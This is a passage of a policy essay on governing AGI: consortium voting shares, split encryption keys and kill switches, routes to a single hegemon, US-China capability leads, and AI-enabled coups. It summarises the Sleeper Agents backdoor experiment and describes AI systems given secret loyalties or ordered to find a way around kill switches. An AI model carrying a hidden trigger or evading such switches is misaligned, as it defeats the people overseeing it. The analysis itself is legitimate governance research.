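Under MacAskill's plan, a simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. These decisions would include choosing the company that builds the AGI, constraining the rules it follows, deploying it and releasing its weights.

If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to make a major decision. The other eight founders together could supply just over that amount. Nobody could make a major decision without the United States, because everyone else together would have only 48%.

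But shares sold to companies and individuals would carry no votes. If the project counts only voting shares, each sale to a company would raise the American percentage. If companies bought all 23%, the voting shares would make up 77% of the total, and the United States' 52% would give it 67.5% of the votes, more than two-thirds by itself.

| Who holds the shares | US share of votes | Extra percentage points needed for two-thirds |
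|---|---|---|
| Governments buy all 23% | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Companies buy half, governments half | 58.8% | 7.9 |
| Companies buy all 23% | 67.5% | none |
| Companies buy all 23%, and countries in good standing cannot vote | 77.6% | none |

The last row is possible because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership, and countries in good standing need not be members. If they could not vote, companies would need to buy only 12 of the 23 points to give the United States two-thirds. The United States would also start with two-thirds, because the shares for sale would have no votes until somebody bought them. The United States would therefore be strongest when the project chose its contractor and wrote the AGI's first rules.

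The remaining check would be the founders' agreement. To pass a major decision, the United States would need the support of five other founders, such as its Five Eyes partners and one chip supplier. Any four founders could block the decision, so the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would have a veto, but only if all four stayed united against a government that protects most of them.

However, MacAskill's draft treaty omits this test and requires only two-thirds of the votes. In the last two rows of the table, the United States could then make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. The omission is probably an oversight, but an allied government should insist on correcting it. Negotiators could also copy Intelsat's rule, which counted the votes cast in addition to the largest member's. Under that rule, the United States would need allied votes however large its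 share became.

Allies should also look closely at which decisions count as major. The treaty would require the AGI's rules to keep it from being loyal to any one country. But if an instruction-following AGI took its daily orders from the project's majority, it would take them from Washington. An order to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks would need allied consent only if someone classed it as a new deployment. The draft's list of major decisions also omits the pace of training, so the United States could probably decide alone whether to slow down during an intelligence explosion.

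### If the host seized the data centres

Votes would count for little if American soldiers occupied the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. To guard against this, MacAskill proposes that the leaders of all the founding countries have access to kill switches for the data centres, and that the project encrypt the model's weights so that only six founders together could unlock them.

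The encryption could use a well-known method for dividing a secret. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and six determine a curve whose equation goes up to the fifth power. The project could choose such a curve at random, use the height where it crosses the vertical axis as the key, and give each founder one other point on it. Any six founders could work out the curve and read off the key, but five could not, because their points would fit every possible key equally well.

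The United States would then need five allies to unlock a stored copy of the AGI, whereas the eight allies could unlock one without the United States. But dividing the key would protect a stored copy from theft much better than it would protect a running one from seizure, because the project would have to decrypt the weights inside its data centres to use the model. Anyone who seized a working data centre might also seize a working AGI, and could copy the weights from the chips' memory unless the hardware prevented it.

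The allies would therefore have to rely mainly on the kill switches. If these depended on an allied leader sending a stop signal, the host could cut the cable first. Chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission to continue, as in Plan A, would be safer. The founders would also have to decide how many of them it would take to stop the project. If any one ally could, and each had a 2% chance per year of doing so through error or spite, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 15% per year. If it took two allies, and their errors were independent, the chance would fall to about 1%. But the host could then prevent a justified shutdown slightly more easily, by intimidating seven of its allies instead of all eight.

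Even a successful shutdown might not restore the partnership. The allies would still have half of the project's computers and enough pieces of the key to run the AGI on them. But the United States could use its own access to the kill switches to shut down the computers on allied territory in return. Both sides would then depend on whatever chips they had outside the project. American companies would probably have far more of these, along with many of the engineers who built the system.

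The safeguards could still deter a hasty seizure. A president who expected to lose the AGI for six months, with China close behind, might decide that cheating was not worth it. The safeguards would give much less protection against a government that had prepared for a year, built replacement data centres and secretly ordered the AGI to find a way around the switches. The founders could make such preparation harder by treating any research on the safeguards as a major decision and keeping allied engineers in the American control rooms.

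MacAskill doubts that Washington would accept shared kill switches. A milder version would let each founder destroy only the chips it owned. The allies could then make the host's AGI slower but not stop it.

American law could also restrain the host, but it could instead release the host from its promises, as the McMahon Act did in 1946. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over a purely American project, including the power to refuse new training runs. An allied project could have a similar board, with some of the seats going to allied experts. A president who ignored the board would then be breaking American law as well as a treaty. Courts might not act fast enough to stop a seizure, but some of the officials needed to carry it out might refuse to take part.

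### Why Washington might agree

The United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. It needs Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips, and many leading researchers are foreigners. MacAskill suggests that allies could promise it first access to advanced chips, or even the entire supply, and refuse to sell to countries outside the agreement. Some researchers who would not work for an American government project might join an international one.

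Allies could also share the cost. Based on past trends, MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Allies might also be able to save time. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that a one-year delay would cost an American data centre more than doubling its electricity price. An ally that could connect a large data centre to its grid a year sooner would therefore have something valuable to sell, even if its power was expensive.

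If these offers failed, allies could threaten to withhold equipment, close their markets to American AI or forbid their citizens to work on it. They could also start a rival project, as European countries did when they founded Airbus to compete with Boeing. MacAskill thinks these threats need not be very convincing, because the allies would be asking for little and the United States would still control most of what happened.

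The threats would work best early. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, chip factories could keep using the ones they had, and existing data centres would go on running. A government that expected AGI within two years might wait out the ban. Allies therefore have the most bargaining power before they are sure that AGI is coming, when few of them would risk a quarrel with Washington over it. They could bargain better if they formed a group first, as MacAskill recommends and as the Europeans did over Intelsat.

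Washington also has strong reasons to refuse. It can already buy most of what it needs from its allies, or press them to supply it, without giving them votes. More members would mean more people who could leak secrets, and American law restricts sharing military technology even with allies. A president would have to explain to voters why a foreign government could switch off the most powerful machines in the country.

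MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, because allies would then be frightened enough to make serious threats. But the same belief would give American leaders more reason to keep AGI for themselves. If they expected AI to matter only as much as electricity did, they would see less danger in sharing it, but also less need for a treaty. An international project probably has its best chance when American leaders take AGI seriously but are not yet confident they can build it alone.

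### One Western project or several

An allied consortium would give AGI in the West a single owner, which might be a mistake even if the allies got good terms. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and colleagues guess that merging the Western projects would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate too much power. They are very unsure of this, but think that anyone confident of the opposite should be less so.

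Some of the usual arguments for a merger are weaker than they look. A single project would end the race between Western companies, but regulation could also slow that race, and competition sometimes makes companies safer, since they might examine one another's systems for faults or publish safety research to look responsible. By pooling its computing power, the West might gain a longer lead over China, which would let the West slow down later. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a large bureaucracy might waste the lead.

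The effect on security is also unclear. One project would have fewer separate systems to protect and more government help protecting them. But it would be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings for spies to penetrate than several smaller projects combined.

Hadshar and colleagues are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell their best models widely, or customers will go elsewhere. They also employ experts who could notice if a rival had secretly built a model to serve one person. A single project would have neither restraint, and the American president could supervise it much more closely than five separate companies. The project's founders could require it to sell access or accept inspections, but a later leader could drop those policies more easily than abolish competition.

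Their argument is stronger if AGI follows instructions. One of the main reasons for a merger is that it might give researchers time to prevent AI from taking over. That reason no longer applies if AGI is obedient, but the danger from whoever gives the orders remains. However, American companies are not independent powers if the government can command them all. Japan would gain little protection from competition between two laboratories that both had to obey the same president, though it might at least be able to buy from both.

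MacAskill's plan would partly answer this criticism by adding foreign governments to those who could object, but it still relies on rules that the strongest member might later ignore. Hadshar and colleagues suggest limiting a central project to the early training and safety testing of models, which several companies would then adapt and sell. Another possibility is to keep the companies separate but require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would limit how far the leader could pull ahead. Allies could ask for the same right, which might be worth more to them than a 2% vote, but more parties would then control the models and the risk of theft would rise.

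They also doubt that a merger is inevitable. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and each still cover its costs. Governments could get what they needed through contracts and partnerships, without creating a single national project. They could therefore postpone a merger, and an ally with no guaranteed share in the merged project would have good reason to argue for delay.

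### What allies are doing now

The largest American-led AI grouping, Pax Silica, which the State Department announced in December 2025, is about supply chains. Leicht's *Forging a Pax Silica* describes it as an exchange in which allies get access to American software and AI infrastructure, and the United States gets access to their chip manufacturing, minerals and advanced production. He sees this as part of a shift in American alliances from shared values towards mutual technological leverage.

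The group grew quickly, and by late June 2026 the EU, Germany and the Netherlands had joined and its membership was about to reach 24, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026). At least seven of MacAskill's nine founders were then members. European doubts about the group are real, although Tao writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in reporting them. France complained that the initiative would "colonize Europe", and the European Commission confirmed that the group's declaration was not legally binding.

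*US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the United States committed $50 million in foreign aid at a summit in Washington that month. This is one twenty-thousandth of the trillion dollars that MacAskill expects a single training run to cost. The members also got a scheme to speed up the movement of valuable AI goods and a training programme with Stanford University. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) calls the group a consortium in its headline, but the members do not jointly own an AI system.

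In November the United States and nine partners signed another declaration on protecting sensitive technologies. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* reports that the declaration creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. India also signed, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. The working groups could help if the members later wanted to jointly deny chips to a rival, as Amodei and MacAskill propose.

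The Carnegie Endowment argues that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and proposes a coalition whose members would pool their sites, electricity, capital and supply chains. An ally with data centres on its territory could tax them, inspect them or, in a crisis, cut off their power. But it could not give orders to the models running inside them unless its contract gave it that right.

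On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. China and Russia are both in the G20, so the compact would not be an alliance against them, and it would leave every AI system with its present controller.

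None of these initiatives gives allies shared control of frontier AI. American companies still decide what to train, subject to American law, and no ally has a vote on the result, part of the encryption key or an off switch. The Netherlands has joined Pax Silica while its lithography machines are still irreplaceable. If it wants a vote in return for them, it will probably have to ask before American factories, or an American AGI, no longer need them.

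## A single hegemon

A country that didn't need its allies' machines and engineers would have little reason to share control with them. Forethought's note on AGI and world government argues that the first project to build AGI might soon need nobody else. That project could then end up ruling the world even if nobody had planned it.

### How the first project could end up in charge

The argument assumes that engineers can make AGI do what they intend, and that the project's governing board gives the orders. The board would also control later systems, because the AGI it commands would help build them. If an intelligence explosion follows, the project will have superintelligence while everyone else has something much weaker. Unless other governments restrain the project quickly, none of them will be able to refuse its demands.

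At that point the project would decide what happened next. It could give its power away, perhaps by publishing the model weights or handing them to political leaders, but nobody could force it to. Forethought calls such a project a de facto world government. It might leave France to run its own schools and courts, but only because it chose not to interfere.

Forethought presents this as one of several possibilities. It considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but the outcome depends heavily on the condition "unless quickly checked". The AGI's power is partly a technical matter, but a check depends on how soon other governments notice and what they can still damage.

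### Speed, scale and concentration

Whether the first project gets that far depends on the speed, scale and concentration of AI progress.

Suppose two projects follow the same path seven months apart. If AI research speeds up tenfold, the leader is ahead by almost six years of progress at the old pace. An air force with aircraft six years newer than its enemy's has a useful advantage but could not disarm that enemy. If research speeds up a hundredfold, the lead is 58 years of progress, comparable to facing an enemy whose aircraft are 58 years older.

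The scale of the explosion determines how long the advantage lasts. If progress soon reached a limit, the second project would reach it seven months after the first, and the leader would have only those months to use its superiority. If progress continued for years, the gap in capability could stay wide throughout.

The concentration of power depends on how much the project can do without outside suppliers. A project can improve its algorithms on chips it already owns, but it needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories to get many more chips, and mines, power stations and assembly plants to build robots. Each supplier could demand access to the AGI in return for its help.

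The best public evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying the company. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and about 80% of the acceleration is tentatively attributed to AI assistance. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

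At twice the old pace, a seven-month lead amounts to fourteen months of progress, far too little to disarm a great power. But METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. The estimates behind that extrapolation vary so widely that they could support almost any date, and a year without bottlenecks would be little evidence of how long an intelligence explosion would last.

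Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A government trying to judge from outside whether a rival was pulling ahead would probably know much less than METR.

### Force, sabotage and surrender

Military force would be the most direct way for a leader to become a hegemon, but a superintelligence would need factories to build it an army. Enemies may notice those factories before the army is ready, when the superintelligence's owner has excellent battle plans but only existing weapons.

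Sabotage needs less hardware, and American models are better than Chinese ones at breaking into networks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The institutes gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The strongest models turned an average of 20 into attacks that could run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 did this with none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

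That network had no active defenders, but a rival's AGI project would have many. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, so the American advantage lies in reliability as well as skill. That advantage may not last long. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models from six or seven months earlier.

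The difficulty of sabotage also depends on the number of rivals. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. An American campaign would therefore have to cover far more targets than a Chinese one, although it could concentrate on the few Chinese data centres large enough to train a frontier model.

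The leader might not need to attack if others chose to join it. Suppose it has 40% of the world's power, and the remaining countries could resist it together. If countries with another 11% accept its offer of medicines and protection, the leader's side has 51%, and the rest are less likely to win. Early joiners could expect the best terms, so a few defections might lead many others to join. But they would have to believe the offer. Forethought warns that countries outside the project might steal the model weights, cut corners on safety or launch strikes if they expected the project to violate their sovereignty later.

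### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In a 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson considers how a country could dominate without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. If its growth kept accelerating after AGI, its economy could become so large that everyone else's was tiny by comparison. He leaves aside whether others would go to war to stop it.

Even steady growth could produce this result fairly quickly. Suppose a state has 25% of world output, roughly the American share today, and grows by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. Its output starts at a third of the rest of the world's. That ratio rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year, so the state passes half of world output after 4.7 years. The table shows how this time varies with the starting share and the growth rate elsewhere.

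| Starting share | Leader's growth per year | Others' growth per year | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 3% | 4.7 | 14 |
| 17% | 30% | 3% | 6.8 | 16 |
| 25% | 30% | 15% | 9.0 | 27 |
| 25% | 30% | 25% | 28 | 84 |

No large economy has sustained growth anywhere near 30%, and China reached about 15% in its best years. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much. His case depends on AGI automating physical work as well as office work, because otherwise the supply of human manual labor would limit growth.

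Davidson treats half of world output as an important threshold because of trade. If larger trading areas grow faster, a country with 25% could not outgrow the others by refusing to trade, since they could form a bloc with 75%. A country with more than half could cut off everyone else and still be the larger trading area. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already have more than half, but an American government that relied on its allies' share would be leading a consortium.

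Cutting off trade would also hurt the leader. Davidson imagines an American economy that has to rediscover everything ASML knows before it can make more chips. But even if a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, a leader that started with more than half of world output would still have more than half. An economy that doubled every few weeks would soon make up the loss. The threat of a break might then be enough to win trade terms that preserved the leader's advantage.

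The last two rows of the table show how much copying could slow the leader. If other countries learned enough from the leader to grow by 25% a year, the leader would need 28 years to reach half of world output. Copying is hard to stop. Davidson says OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance improved with more computing power, made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can train their own models on the answers they buy, and engineers can take apart an imported robot.

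A government that wanted to outgrow the world would therefore have to ban many sales that would make its own citizens richer. Competing American companies would lobby against the ban, and many voters would dislike cutting off friendly democracies. Davidson thinks the group most likely to try to outgrow the world is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to exclude authoritarian countries. In a single state, unlike in a bloc, one part would be unlikely to break away and outgrow the rest, because the government could prevent it.

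An economic lead might still be temporary. Once the leader had discovered every useful technology, its growth would slow and the others could catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by taking resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a state that collected most of the rest would have an overwhelming advantage. He does not know whether a state with 60% of world output would get only 60% of those resources or could use a head start to take nearly all of them.

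### The size of the present leads

According to Epoch AI, which tracks the capabilities of AI models, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Other estimates from 2026 are similar. CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind. In November, Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American lead at six to nine months.

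The gap sometimes looks much smaller. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a difference of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed, but the cyber tests a week later found Kimi K3 well behind. Models that score within a few percentage points of each other on a general benchmark can still differ greatly in the skills that matter most for sabotage. All these comparisons use released models, and both countries may have better ones they haven't released.

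The United States is further ahead in computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that it has nine times as much AI computing power as China, while Freedom Frequency puts it at about seven times. Extra chips speed up research less than proportionally, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart and might do research 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. By the same rule, a single American project with the full nine-to-one advantage would be about three times as fast as a single Chinese one.

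With that advantage, the American lead should have been growing steadily, yet it is still about seven months. Copying probably explains part of this. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap* that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts also credit the companies' greater efficiency. Chips may also matter more from now on, because AI systems have only recently become good enough to do much of the research.

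No American company has a comparable lead over the others. In October, Mantell and Stewart found Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra level at the top of Epoch's index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon closer to the frontier than at any time since February. A month later, Parekh (2026) also rated Anthropic and OpenAI level on model score in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion and OpenAI's about $70 billion. Parrack says failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, which is enough to change which company leads.

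The value of a seven-month lead depends mainly on how fast factories and robots can reproduce. Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI. At that rate, if two countries started with equal industries, a seven-month lead would give the leader 50% more capital. If capital doubled every three months, the leader would have five times as much, and if it doubled every month, 128 times as much. The present lead would therefore produce a hegemon only if industry, as well as software, grew at an unprecedented speed.

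### What could stop a hegemon

Nuclear weapons would probably be the longest-lasting obstacle. A state with 2% of world output and a few dozen warheads can still destroy the leader's capital, so economic dominance alone would not make it obey. But it could hardly use those warheads to stop the leader from growing. In the first row of the table, the leader's share rises by five or six percentage points a year, and no single year's rise would be worth a nuclear war. Powell's model also suggests that such gradual shifts need not lead to an attack. A nuclear-armed state that fell behind might therefore stay independent but lose nearly all its influence over everything else.

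Theft of model weights could wipe out a lead in software overnight. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can steal the weights, and cites a RAND study that found the leading companies are not on track to secure themselves against a hostile state. The thief would get an equally good model but no extra chips to run it on. If China stole the best American model tomorrow, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies, and its research might soon pull ahead again. A commenter on Forethought's essay predicts that cyberattacks will become much harder against a country that is further into an intelligence explosion. A country that is behind should therefore expect its best chance of theft to come early.

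An embargo on chip equipment would also work best early, and it would constrain a lone hegemon more than a consortium that included the suppliers. Forethought points out that a multilateral project could own the entire chip supply chain and would have fewer adversaries, so outsiders would find it harder to restrain. Including allies would make a project less likely to become a tyranny, but more likely to dominate everyone outside it.

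Fast followers are a weaker obstacle than the seven-month average suggests, because the leader could stop helping them. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into those from China's own chips, talent and data, and those from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). They single out distillation as both important and fixable. An American government that wanted hegemony could forbid companies to sell their best models, and Chinese progress would then depend much more on homegrown work. The companies would lose most of their income from those models, so the government could not keep the ban in place for long unless it was willing to pay for the models itself.

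Physical bottlenecks would slow everyone but hurt the leader most, because they would give others time to use the remaining checks. A leader that needed five years to build enough robots and interceptors would face spies, embargoes and possible attacks throughout that time. If it needed only five months, it would finish while most governments were still debating what was happening.

### Why a government is more likely than a company

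If a company approached superintelligence, its government could still take it over by force. Forethought expects the result to be a state project anyway, but one that officials had set up hastily and without foreign partners. No foreign government has the same power over a state project.

A company would also need physical power. In Davidson's example, a company acquires $1 trillion of the world's roughly $400 trillion of productive physical capital and has nine months before competitors catch up. Its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion in that time. At his estimate of one doubling a year, this would take nine years. Davidson has since become less sceptical, because a company that had already been through an explosion in software might build machines that reproduce much faster.

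A company does have some advantages. It can act with a single purpose, refuse trades that help its competitors and keep its technology to itself. It could also fight in court, lobby, and make the government so dependent on its services that officials were afraid to interrupt them. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for European policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, includes an ending in which a handful of firms control AI so completely that governments cannot challenge them. The scenario starts from AI agents that still need human oversight, so it relies on economic dependence rather than a sudden leap to superintelligence.

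At present, a government that fell out with one leading American company could buy similar models from another. A company would have to eliminate its competitors before it could make the state dependent on it alone, and the easiest way to do that would be a merger approved in Washington. A few politicians and executives working together are a more realistic danger than a company acting alone, because the politicians could call off the police and the executives could supply the AGI.

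### A Chinese hegemon

China would have to pass the same tests, and it does worse on most of those that involve software. It has between a ninth and a seventh of America's computing power. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain. He also cites trade data suggesting that smugglers brought in $3 billion of chips through Malaysia. Private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to The Next Web, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States, though those figures exclude Chinese state spending.

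Even if China built AGI first, it might not stay ahead. If it had a seven-month head start but the Americans then did research 1.9 times as fast as China, they would catch up less than eight months after building their own AGI. China could prevent this only if its AGI sped up Chinese research enough in those seven months to outweigh the American advantage in chips, or if it used the time for sabotage.

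China is stronger than the United States in physical capacity. According to The Next Web, it installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate and leads in energy infrastructure. Davidson thinks China could produce more than half of world output if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial expansion. In the growth example, starting from about 17% of world output instead of 25% would delay that point by only two years. But a Chinese-led bloc would have a harder time than an American-led one because most other rich economies are American allies.

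Chinese companies also give away model weights, which are much of what a hegemon would have to protect. Axios reported that Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within two weeks of the model's release. Beijing could order its companies to stop, and would probably meet less resistance than Washington would if it forbade sales. For the same reason, a Chinese company is even less likely than an American one to escape its government's control.

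The remaining obstacles would affect the two countries differently. American nuclear forces are several times larger than China's, so a Chinese attempt at conquest would face a stronger deterrent than an American one. Withholding chip equipment would threaten China less, because the Netherlands already refuses to sell it the most advanced machines. If China learned to make these machines itself, it would depend less on foreign suppliers than the United States does, and it would no longer lose much if a war over Taiwan destroyed the factories that make American chips.

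## To whom the coalition would answer

A hegemon, American or Chinese, would have no equal to restrain it. The members of a condominium or a consortium could at least restrain one another. But most of the world's people would live outside the coalition, and even citizens of member countries might have little say in what the coalition did. Both groups would want to know who could restrain all the members at once, since governments that watch each other closely may still agree on how to treat everyone else.

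### Powers that check each other

The UN Security Council is the nearest existing example. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have permanent seats, and ten other countries serve two-year terms. A resolution needs nine votes and, except on procedural matters, fails if any permanent member votes against it.

In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure power on such a committee. They imagined members joining a resolution one at a time in random order, and counted how often each member's vote made it pass. On today's Council, an elected member casts the deciding vote only if it joins ninth, after all five permanent members and three other elected ones. Each elected member does so in about 0.19% of orders, so the ten together have less than 2% of the power.

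Each permanent member of the UN Security Council can use its veto to protect itself from the other four. In February 2022, the day after it invaded Ukraine, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring the invasion. A permanent member can also veto enforcement of a court ruling against it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua. The UN Charter lets the winner of a case appeal to the Security Council if the loser does not comply. Nicaragua appealed, and the United States vetoed the resolution calling for compliance.

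The Security Council's permanent members have sometimes restrained one another by other means. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed two resolutions that would have hindered their attack on Egypt. The United States then refused to help support the pound, and both countries withdrew.

Outsiders have occasionally restrained the Council as a whole, because it depends on them to carry out its decisions. In 2001 it required all UN members to freeze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman suspected of financing terrorism, without giving him a hearing. The European Court of Justice ruled against the EU's freeze in 2008. The next year the Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases, presumably because sanctions would be much less effective if European courts did not uphold them. A coalition whose AGI could block bank accounts without outside help would not face this pressure.

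### Partners who protect each other

In 1820, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed at Troppau to act together against revolutions, by force if necessary. Austrian troops put down a revolt in Naples the next year, and in 1849 a Russian army helped Austria crush one in Hungary. Britain objected to the agreement but did not prevent any of this.

Washington and Beijing could reach a similar understanding without liking each other's system of government. Each would rely for its safety on a treaty with the other's present leaders, and a revolution in China or a hostile new president in the United States might end that treaty. Each would therefore have reason to help the other's leaders stay in power, perhaps by sharing what its AGI had learned about their opponents.

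Rival governments often help each other's dissidents. During the Cold War the United States paid for Radio Free Europe, which broadcast uncensored news to Soviet satellite states, and dissidents there could hope for help from abroad. If rivals controlled AGI jointly, they might agree to end this kind of help in their first round of negotiations. Allied democracies would be less likely to do so, since a government that helped a neighbour's president outstay his term would have to answer to its own voters. But even a self-enforcing coalition, in which no member could safely expel another, might give the people under it no protection.

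### Rulers who need fewer people

Rulers have always needed help. In March 1920 rebel troops took Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, workers went on strike, and he fled within five days. Taxpayers have had similar power. Charles I governed England without a parliament for eleven years, but had to call one in 1640 because he needed money to fight the Scots.

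Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without the help of many other people. With fewer people involved, the plot would be much easier to keep secret. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of warning someone. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If obedient AGIs do most of the work and only ten people have to know, the chance rises to about 90%. A government that earned its income from AGI-run industry would also have less to fear from a strike or a tax revolt.

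Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. A president could have military AIs obey the president personally, so that no officer would be in a position to refuse an illegal order. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that they appeared lawful but served that person when it mattered. Because AI systems help build their successors, this loyalty could pass into later models and into the armies and ministries that used them. A small group might also keep the most capable systems for itself and plan a coup with far better strategic advice and hacking tools than were available to anyone who might resist.

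The worry about secret loyalties has some experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with hidden flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. However, the researchers had planted it themselves and knew what to look for, so their experiment does not measure how often a determined inspector would miss a secret loyalty.

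Joint control should help against secret loyalties, because every member would have its engineers check whether the AGI favoured another member. They would have less reason to check whether it favoured all the members' leaders over their citizens. Joint control gives no protection against exclusive access, because exclusive access is the purpose of a controlling coalition.

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help anyone with a coup, and let outside experts check that the systems do refuse. An AGI that refused illegal orders would replace some of the protection that reluctant officers used to provide. But its controllers would have to accept this limit on their control before they had the power to reject it. They could also change the law before giving an order. In March 1933 the German parliament, with many of its members under arrest or in hiding,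 gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without it, so an AGI that refused only illegal orders would then have carried out any order that government made legal.

### How long it could last

Past tyrannies tended to soften or fall. In extracts published by Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan notes that killing in the Soviet Union fell greatly after Stalin died, and that Mao's death let China return to relatively normal life. Totalitarian regimes need successors who still believe in the cause. They could raise them by shutting out foreign influence, but they would then fall behind their rivals. Caplan concludes that the great dangers are any technology that solves the problem of succession and, in politics, movement towards world government, which would remove the rivals.

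A controlling coalition with obedient AGI could create both dangers. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years. Because computers can copy information without errors, the institution could store its goals in many places, regularly compare the copies, and repair any that had changed. Its AGIs would not grow old, and it could test new ones before trusting them with power. It would also have to be safe from attack, which the three think is possible if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself.

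This shows what a coalition could do if it wanted to. Its founders might prefer to leave later generations free, or they might not agree on which goals to preserve. Two governments with opposed ideologies might agree only to preserve their own positions, which would be a bad basis for a constitution that could last a million years.

In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5%. He also warned that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could become the excuse for world government, and that unification might be the greater threat. His warning applies closely to a coalition formed out of fear. He admits that the 5% figure is a guess, and it is far too old to account for today's AI.

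80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* is more reassuring about the obstacles to a lasting totalitarian regime, which would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. But a controlling coalition would already have dealt with its most important competitors, and AGI could help it with the other obstacles.

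One reader of Caplan's extracts expected a planned world federation to be safer because a would-be dictator could not blame a foreign enemy for the country's troubles. Herd's hope for a ruler without rivals is similar. But a coalition that bans other AGIs could always point to enemies, since anyone with enough chips might be building an AGI in secret.

### The old argument about world government

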